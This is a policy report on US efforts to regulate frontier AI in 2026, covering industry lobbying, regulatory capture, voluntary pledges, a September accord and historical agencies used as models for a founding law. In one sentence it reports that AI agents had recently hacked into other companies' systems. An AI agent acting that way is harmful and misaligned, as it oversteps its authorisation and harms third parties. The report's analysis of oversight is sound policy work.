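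On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a regulator. The letter is better evidence of sincere concern than a company statement, since many signatories presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

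David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which helped set off September's alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The letter makes that harder to believe, because so many people had already asked for a slower pace weeks earlier.

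People also move between the companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a research non-profit and then led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing office was then called. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the largest funder of AI safety work, both joined Anthropic in 2025. Few people understand these systems, and any regulator would need to hire some of those who do. The legal scholar James Kwak has warned of "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions, even without bribery, because they like and respect the people in it.

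Evaluators inside the companies face the same risk. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had access much like an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements allow OpenAI to redact confidential material and ask for publication delays.

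Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that the supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one interviewee described watching "the capture set in" within three weeks. Those examiners had legal authority and government salaries, whereas the evaluators at AI companies depend on agreements that the companies chose to make.

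### Amodei's plan and the charge against it

Anthropic's requests have changed several times in 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and that state laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

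Then in October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from the company. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 already uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but it does so to decide what companies must report on. A high threshold matters more when officials must meet it before they can act. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes.

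On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test and audit them.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over the building of its successors. VandeHei and Allen describe a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.
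5. The government must be able to pace the most advanced development. It could block training or releases.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the plan a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

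Sacks, objecting from the other side, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it, and one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Sacks added that businesses now use many small custom models, for which such rules would not work at all.

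Legislators can answer much of this by exempting small companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But safety advocates have long warned that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks might also cover some of the models that worry them, and a narrow one would strengthen his case.

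Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to let injured people sue. Product liability doesn't require a new agency, which companies could capture. But it applies only after harm has occurred, and a company can't cover the damages from a catastrophe if they exceed its assets.

Sacks has been accused of capture too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, argues that he has steered policy to suit an industry in which he has extensive investments. Neither this charge nor the one against Anthropic yet meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. No AI regulator exists for Anthropic to capture, and Sacks may oppose regulation because he thinks it harmful. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, distrusts both camps and wants Congress to regulate AI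 without leaving the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines an OpenAI framework under which the Commerce Department's testing office would evaluate every frontier model before release. But the office could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the office missed its deadline. Until 1962, American drug law similarly let a company sell a new drug if the regulator missed its deadline.

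### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two networks dominated, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
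|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
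| Some results in November | Lost South Carolina's Senate race and a Montana House seat; won a Florida House seat | Won Nebraska's Senate race; lost the same Florida House seat |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it appears, because money given for one purpose can often free up a group's other money for something else.

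The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

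Both networks mostly lost where they backed Republicans, so the swing towards Democrats probably mattered more than the money. Bores's defeat was only a partial victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost that race despite spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

Political funds can also gain influence through fear. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that gives money to likely winners and attacks critics. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites this year but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She argues that much of its influence had come from legislators' belief that it usually wins. If the same is true of AI money, the November results weakened its influence, although Leading the Future still has more cash than most advocacy groups will ever raise.

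### Two readings of industry support

Company leaders may sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous, that no company can slow down alone without falling too far behind, and that only a law can bind them all. Or the leading companies may want rules that they can afford and rivals can't, or a mild law that heads off a harsher one. DuPont's history suggests that one company can have both motives. Advocates can't see motives, but they can watch what companies do when a rule would hurt their interests.

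| What to watch | Points to sincerity | Points to self-interest | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Companies accept exemptions for them | Companies want equal duties for all | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which is lighter on smaller firms |
| Power to refuse | They support it with a threshold officials can meet | They want reviews that can't stop a release | Amodei supports it, but Anthropic's leaked draft set a high threshold |
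| State laws | They keep them until a federal law is as strict | They seek preemption first | Anthropic took the first position in June; Leading the Future wants to override them |
| Costs before any law | They slow down alone | They wait for a mandate | Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by six weeks |
| Public and private positions | Lobbyists and donations match the speeches | They pull the other way | Brockman called for limits on AI while funding Leading the Future |

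Anthropic looks more sincere than OpenAI on most of these signs, though the evidence is thin. A six-week delay is short, and only the company knows what else might have caused it. Brockman's two positions may be consistent, since he could want a single light federal law with a limit on the most powerful systems. A better test will come when a committee asks companies to comment on particular clauses, such as who pays the evaluators and whether officials can act on suspicion.

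Advocates who work closely with a company also need to stay free to oppose it. The environmental groups in USCAP lacked that freedom. Some large donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic, so advocates might have felt a similar constraint in October. They publicly objected to Anthropic's draft anyway, and the company agreed to revise it.

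## When pledges and commissions take the place of regulation

A company that dislikes a proposed law can offer a pledge instead. Governments under pressure often accept, because a pledge takes only weeks to arrange and needs no legislative vote. Appointing a commission is nearly as quick, and it lets politicians postpone a decision without refusing one. Some pledges and commissions have led to strong regulators, but many have led to nothing.

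### How a symbolic response works

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that the public often lost interest once a regulatory law had passed, even when officials barely enforced it, because companies and the public want different things. Companies are organised and want something tangible, such as a licence or a higher price. Most citizens can't follow the details and mainly want to feel that someone is dealing with the threat. A politician can please both by passing a stern-sounding law and leaving the companies more or less alone. Edelman cited American antitrust law as an example of how even a binding statute could be largely symbolic.

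A pledge can weaken the push for regulation. People who see a president and several chief executives sign a document may assume that the problem is being handled and have less reason to write to their representatives. The coalition that demanded action tends to divide, because its moderates want to improve the deal while others call it a sham. Legislators facing a difficult vote can say that the pledge deserves time to work. By the time anyone can show that it has failed, the press may have stopped covering the issue.

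This theory is hard to test, since the public may also go quiet because a problem has improved. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied something easier to measure, which was how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned job discrimination without saying what an employer had to do about it. In a 1992 study, she surveyed 346 organisations and traced when they set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. Those closest to government moved first. She argued that such offices made employers appear to take the law seriously, while managers could go on hiring much as before.

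In 2011 Lauren Edelman and four colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat a company's grievance procedure or written policy as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. By adopting these measures, employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

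But some of these internal offices did make a difference. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used the workforce reports that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to follow 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Making particular staff or committees responsible for the results did the most to bring women and Black people into management, while diversity training did little. Some programmes worked better in companies that also had to answer to federal officials as government contractors. An AI company's internal safety team could be useful under the same conditions, but outsiders could not tell without reports like those employers file with the commission.

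### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg drafted the proposal for a nuclear freeze, which covered testing, production and deployment. That November, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for it. A rally for the freeze in Central Park in June 1982 drew between half a million and a million people. By the end of that year the freeze had been on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. Nine of the states approved it, and about 60 per cent of those voting were in favour.

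Opponents of the nuclear freeze campaign soon adopted the word "freeze" themselves. In 1982 Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels, which meant building up first and freezing later. President Reagan endorsed it, and members of Congress could say they supported a freeze while voting against the campaign's version.

The House rejected the nuclear freeze campaign's resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed an amended one by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. The amended resolution asked the president to negotiate a freeze but did not itself limit any weapon. Twenty days later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The House has 435 members, so at least 80 of them must have voted for both the freeze and the missile, a clear case of symbolic voting. The Senate turned the freeze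 down that October, and in 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 states to Reagan. The campaign shrank and in 1987 merged with an older peace group.

Historians disagree about whether the campaign still changed arms control. Reagan took office hostile to arms talks, but he opened negotiations on long-range missiles in the same month as the Central Park rally. In 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of shorter-range missiles. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze as a serious threat to its weapons programme. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, also concluded that public pressure helped bring the administration into negotiations.

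The case against crediting the protests relies on Reagan's own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons and on Mikhail Gorbachev, who made most of the concessions in the 1987 treaty. David Meyer, who wrote a history of the campaign, combines the two views in a way that fits the evidence better. He argues that the administration returned to negotiations and softened its language partly because of the protests, and that this removed the sense of emergency that had kept people marching. The talks were a real gain, but they helped end the campaign that had won them, and it left behind no office or law that could put pressure on the next president.

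### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared new laws, and in 1988 its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. In the programme's early years, the association expelled nobody for breaking them, and outsiders did not check whether members complied.

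Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), following members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law had required factories to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since the late 1980s. They weighted each release by its toxicity, then compared each plant with others of the same size and in the same line of business.

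Companies that polluted more than others of their size and industry were more likely to join. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that dirtier companies could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work, because they faced no penalty. They could not rule out that the programme also pushed non-members to improve, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its benefit.

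Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An accident can destroy a company's plant and hurt its workers, while air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that explains the difference, AI companies are likely to more reliably keep promises to protect their own secrets and systems than promises that benefit everyone else.

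These researchers could check the pledge only because a law forced plants to publish their figures. The industry's own reports would not have been enough.

### Britain's fertility regulator

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in July 1978. No British law covered the technique or research on the embryos it produced. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of doctors, scientists, lawyers and others. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing body set up by statute and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. Three of its sixteen members published a dissent opposing any research on embryos.

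The government might easily have taken no action on the report. No mass movement was asking for a fertility regulator, and the anti-abortion groups that ran the largest campaign on the subject wanted a ban on embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give preliminary approval to a private member's bill that would have imposed one. Its opponents then used up the time available for debate, and the bill failed.

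That vote frightened scientists. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body quickly set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics, approved research and published annual reports. It could withdraw approval but could not close a clinic. Researchers, patients and sympathetic members of Parliament formed a campaign group called Progress to argue for research under strict rules. They now wanted a statute, because only one could protect them from a ban.

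The government finally introduced a bill in 1989, with alternative clauses that would either ban embryo research or allow it on embryos up to 14 days old. The Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or keep embryos without a licence, and the regulator started work in August 1991. It has carried out inspections and renewed or refused licences ever since.

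The committee therefore led to a lasting institution, though it took nine years from appointment to the first licence. Warnock's group gave Parliament a workable limit, the voluntary body showed that inspection was practical, and the threat of a ban gave the people who would be regulated a lot to lose from delay. Most AI companies, by contrast, can operate comfortably without any federal law. British fertility clinics were also small, and many belonged to a health service that the government already ran.

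### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined later. The White House presented the commitments as a first step that would last until regulations on the same matters came into force.

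Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The scores probably understate what companies did, particularly on security, where disclosing too much could help a thief. Still, commitments offer little reassurance when the public can't check whether companies have kept them.

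At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and commit not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Four more companies signed afterwards. By March 2025, the non-profit METR counted twelve companies with published policies. The deadline made it easy to see which companies were late. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians, organised by PauseAI, accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing a model in March without full safety information. Google denied it, and no official was responsible for settling the dispute.

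The Seoul pledge became law in one place, California, where SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the safety framework it has published. Signatories had less reason to fight a duty they had already accepted in public. By contrast, the reporting duties that grew out of the White House commitments ended when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

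Trump's government has preferred voluntary arrangements too. Newsday reported that in June 2026 he signed an order for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI systems, allowing 30 days for each. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, told CGTN (2026) that the order was a step in the right direction but that the government must have the power to block dangerous releases.

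Three months later came the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a single page that Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. All but SpaceX had signed the 2023 commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out the four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The areas include cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats.
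2. A team inside the company makes sure that these controls are working.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls.

The reports go to company boards, and the accord does not require anyone to send them to the government or publish them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignores the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

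The accord's defenders make a reasonable case. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles that sets expectations. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said that it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

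Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should rely so heavily on self-policing when AI agents had recently hacked into other companies' systems. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, so the accord is easier to keep but would change less.

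On the day of the signing, Senator Cruz blocked a bill that would have set binding standards. Talks in the Senate had already stalled, so the accord wasn't to blame. AI was still climbing the list of Americans' priorities in Navigator's polls a month later, so the accord didn't calm the public as Murray Edelman's theory would predict. It didn't silence its signatories either, since Dario Amodei published his five principles for a law two months later. It may affect Congress in 2027, when opponents of a bill will be able to say that the companies already have an agreement and auditors.

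The administration has since created a "Super Intelligence Force". On 4 October Trump named its leaders, who include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, planned a system for companies to report incidents, and discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not say what they would do about it.

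On 3 December the six companies agreed to have an internal team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

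Nobody has set a standard for the auditors either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she would gain from a stricter rule, but the question is a good one. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. After the Enron fraud, Congress decided that financial auditors chosen and paid by their clients needed public inspection, and in 2002 it created a body to do it.

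### A commission on AI

In October Baird, who advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, proposed that Congress appoint an AI commission of legislators, former officials, companies, public-interest groups and independent experts. It would make its first report within six months, on four matters:

- what the federal government should do, and which abilities it lacks
- what developers and the businesses that use their models must do, and how to enforce it
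- how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

She wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review straight away, without waiting for the answers. Otherwise, the proposal would be much easier to use as a reason for delay.

Baird's precedents are mixed. In 1996 a commission on intelligence recommended more attention to terrorism, but eight years later the 9/11 Commission found that the agencies were still suited to the Cold War. The 9/11 Commission was much more successful. It reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had passed a law creating the post of director of national intelligence, which still exists. Nearly 3,000 people had died, their families lobbied hard, and the commissioners kept campaigning after the report. Jordan Tama,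 a political scientist who studied national-security commissions, found that those appointed after a crisis were more likely to bring about reform.

Congress has already tried studying AI. A national security commission on AI reported in 2021, mostly on how to stay ahead of China. A House task force published a long bipartisan report in December 2024. Duball reports that by September 2026 Speaker Johnson was saying that technological change had "rendered obsolete" its principles and proposals. A commission appointed in January 2027 could not report before the summer. By then Congress might have a better-informed bill, but half of what may be a short period of public attention would have passed.

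A commission could still be worthwhile for both sides. Those who think it is too early for a regulator would get a hearing before Congress chose a design, and those who want one might win over Republicans who would never vote for a bill written by safety groups. Much depends on whether the commission is told to draft a statute, with a date set for a vote on it, or only to explore the issues.

### Telling a first step from a substitute

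The cases here suggest four signs that a nonbinding measure may lead to a binding one. It has a deadline, so that failure becomes visible while people are still paying attention. Someone outside the industry decides whether companies have complied. The results are public. A rule takes effect automatically if the pledge fails.

In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates. Under the law, if the agency missed those dates, companies could no longer bury the untreated waste. Lawyers called these provisions "hammer" clauses. Industry usually gains from a slow regulator, but the clauses gave it a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency largely met the dates.

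| Measure | Deadline | Outside enforcer | Public results | Default if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze resolution, 1983 | No | No | Not applicable | None |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | No | No | Yes, because a separate law required them | None |
| Voluntary fertility licensing, 1985–91 | No fixed date | A professional body without legal power | Annual reports | A ban was a real possibility |
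| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | Left to each company | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | February 2025 | No | Safety frameworks, from most signatories | None |
| September 2026 accord | December 2026 and January 2027 | A task force with no stated penalties | Not required | None |

Six cases are too few to prove that the signs predict anything. But fertility licensing, the only case that ended in a strong regulator, had no fixed deadline or legal enforcer. The scientists did dread the alternative, which suggests that the default matters most.

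The accord scores better than the 2023 commitments, and existing law may give it some force. If a company writes the promised controls into its California safety framework, the state can fine it for ignoring them. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can sue companies that deceive the public, so falsely claiming to have met the accord could be illegal. Both routes depend on companies saying publicly what they have done.

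Congress could supply the missing default in a short bill. After a set date, the bill might bar any developer without a published independent audit from releasing a more capable model until the Commerce Department's testing office has examined it. Opponents could fairly object that this decides in advance that regulation is the answer, and that a slow auditor could hold up a harmless product. Supporters could reply that the rule would never affect a company that kept its promise. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, about two weeks after the boards are due to meet, and legislators could then ask the companies for their auditors' findings.

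## What the founding law lets an agency do

When Congress passes a binding law, opponents who would have preferred a voluntary pledge help write it. In 1964 they removed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's power to issue orders from the bill that created it. Clauses on proof, deadlines and lawsuits get little press attention, but they largely determine whether officials can act against a company that resists.

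### Why opponents and supporters both weaken an agency

In a 1989 essay, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that much of the bad design in American agencies is deliberate. A company wants its new department to work, but a public agency has opponents, and Congress gives them so many chances to block a bill that supporters have to bargain with them. Opponents who can't stop an agency ask for things that will slow it down, such as splitting its powers among several bodies, adding appeals, or making officials prove more before they act. They can defend each request as fairness to companies, sometimes rightly.

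Supporters also constrain the agency. They know that a hostile president may one day run it, so they write detailed duties and deadlines into the law while they have the votes. Those rules also bind the friendly officials who run it first. Presidents, by contrast, prefer agencies that answer to them, because voters blame them for whatever the government does. *The politics of structural choice*, adambrown.info's reading notes on Moe's 1990 follow-up essay, lists the two pressures on interest groups as political uncertainty and political compromise.

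It is hard to think of a statute that would count against the theory, since a vague clause can count as sabotage and a rigid one as self-protection. In a doctoral thesis, McCubbins (1983) argued more narrowly that the structure of an industry and the preferences of the interest groups involved largely determine the form of the law, a claim that evidence could disprove.

### Three agencies of the early 1970s

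Moe's main examples were three agencies that the federal government founded between 1970 and 1973.

| | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main designers | Nixon's advisers for the agency, Senator Edmund Muskie and his colleagues for its powers over air | Unions and Democrats, bargaining with Nixon and business groups | A study commission and consumer advocates, with concessions to business |
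| Place | Separate agency under one head, whom the president can dismiss | Labor Department | Independent commission of five members with seven-year terms |
| What officials had to show | For air, that a limit protects health, whatever the cost | That a standard is feasible and, after a 1980 court ruling, that the risk is significant | That a rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk |
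| Deadlines | Dates for officials, states and carmakers | Two years to adopt existing industry standards | A set number of days for each step in writing a rule |
| Who could sue | Any person, against a polluter or the agency | Employers and workers over a standard, workers over imminent danger | Consumers and companies over a rule |

Consumer advocates did not trust the existing health department to police manufacturers, so they asked for a new commission with fixed terms. Business groups preferred the department. The compromise created the commission but, in most cases, barred it from drafting its own safety standards, requiring it to invite outsiders to write each one and accept a suitable offer. Weingast (1978), another doctoral thesis, discusses this "offeror process" alongside the commission's inadequate analytic capacity. A trade body for swimming pool companies drafted the first standard,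 which covered pool slides. It took effect in 1976, and two years later a court struck out parts of it for lack of evidence. The law also required the commission to warn a company 30 days before publishing information that identified the company's product. The adambrown.info notes on Moe's 1989 essay, *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, quote his verdict that the commission's structure "was a means of political attack and defense".

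When Congress designed OSHA, unions wanted the Labor Department to write the rules, inspect workplaces and punish employers, while business and the Nixon administration wanted separate boards. Congress let the department write rules and inspect workplaces, but put research in a different department and created a three-member commission to hear employers' appeals. The unions feared that officials would delay, so they won a requirement that the agency quickly adopt existing industry standards. In May 1971 OSHA adopted about 4,400 of them at once. Many had begun as voluntary advice, and one covered the shape of toilet seats. Employers ridiculed them for years, and in 1978 the agency withdrew more than 900. Moe wrote that OSHA began with "awkward agency-forcing mechanisms" that labour had imposed, so here the agency's supporters harmed it as much as its opponents did.

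### Why an agency without a founding law lasted

The EPA was created by an executive reorganisation, and Congress has never passed a law founding it. In July 1970 Nixon sent Congress a plan to combine pollution offices from several departments. Under the rules of the time, the plan would take effect unless either house voted against it within 60 days. The agency opened that December with thousands of staff who already had work to do.

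The agency's protection came later, as Congress gave it duties over air in 1970, water in 1972, drinking water in 1974 and hazardous waste in 1976, each in a separate statute. A president who closed the agency would still have to see that those laws were carried out, or face lawsuits. Presidents also can't use the reorganisation power to move the offices back, because Congress let it lapse in the 1980s.

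AI safety advocates could copy this order of events. The Commerce Department's testing office also has no founding statute, and each duty that Congress wrote into law would make the office harder to abolish. But it has far fewer powers to build on than the EPA had in 1970.

### How citizens forced the agency to act

Senator Muskie had watched earlier pollution laws achieve little because officials missed dates that nobody enforced. The Clean Air Act of 1970 therefore set out a chain of deadlines:

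1. The EPA had to propose national limits for the main air pollutants within 30 days and issue them 90 days later.
2. Each state then had nine months to submit a plan for meeting the limits.
3. The EPA had four months to approve or reject the plan, and had to write one itself if the state failed.
4. States had three years from approval to meet the limits that protect health, with a possible extension of two years.

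After giving 60 days' notice, any person could sue a polluter for breaking the rules, or the EPA's head for neglecting a duty the law required. A judge could order the other side to pay the legal costs. Deadlines made lawsuits against the agency much easier to win, because a judge may hesitate to decide whether a pollution limit is scientifically right but can easily see that an agency has missed a date.

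Lead was regulated through this process. The law required the EPA to list pollutants that endangered health and came from many sources. By the mid-1970s officials accepted that lead met both conditions, but they preferred to cut the lead in petrol instead of listing it. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and in 1976 the courts ruled that the agency had to list lead. The listing set a deadline for a national limit, which the agency issued in October 1978. Lead companies challenged the limit and lost.

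Deadlines can also force officials to make absurd proposals. After a Californian city sued, a court ordered the EPA to write a smog plan for Los Angeles. In January 1973 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, proposed rationing petrol to cut the area's use by as much as 80 per cent in the smoggy months. The rationing never happened, and in 1977 Congress extended the deadlines.

Citizen lawsuits would be harder to use to force an agency to issue an overdue AI rule. American courts usually require people who sue to show that they have suffered, or will soon suffer, a concrete injury. People who breathe smog can show this, but it would be much harder for people worried about a loss of control that hasn't happened, so a clause letting anyone sue might achieve little. State attorneys general, who can sue companies on behalf of their residents, may be better placed if Congress gives them a clear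 right to enforce the law.

### The choices in a founding law

The drafters of any regulatory law face at least eight choices that affect how strong the agency will be.

| Choice | Weaker form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An office in a department that promotes the industry | A separate agency |
| Leadership | A head whom a minister appoints and dismisses | A head or commission that the Senate confirms |
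| Funding | A yearly vote in Congress | Company fees or another steady source |
| Entry and inspection | Companies send in documents | Officials enter, test and copy records |
| Stopping a product | Officials must prove danger | The company must prove safety first |
| Penalties | A small fixed maximum | Fines that grow with revenue, and prosecution |
| Outsiders' lawsuits | Only the government can sue | Others can sue companies and the agency |
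| State law | Federal rules replace state rules | Federal rules set a minimum |

Some of these choices provide insulation, meaning legal protection from control by the president or ministers. Selin (2013) scored 321 federal agencies on 50 legal features that provide insulation and sorted the features into two kinds, limits on whom a president can appoint and limits on political review of an agency's decisions. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission made fixed terms a much weaker protection, so drafters now have more reason to look at funding and enforcement.

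The stronger form of a legal provision isn't always better. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, which lets the agency hire more reviewers but also makes it depend on the companies it reviews.

Who bears the burden of proof may matter most. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which was already one of the best-documented causes of cancer. A 1976 law on toxic chemicals required the agency to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy, and in 1991 a court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not done so. Under drug law, by contrast, the company has to supply the evidence, and the product stays off the market if the evidence is poor.

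### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed very different homes for AI oversight.

| Bill | Who would be in charge | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, introduced 2025 | Energy Department | Compulsory testing programme, with no deployment unless the developer complies |
| Warner, July 2026 | National Security Agency for tests, with a new board setting the methods | 21 days' access to a model |
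| Lieu and Moran, July 2026 | Homeland Security Department | Emergency orders to companies |
| Obernolte and Trahan (FRONTIER Act), July 2026 | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | Published safety plans, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
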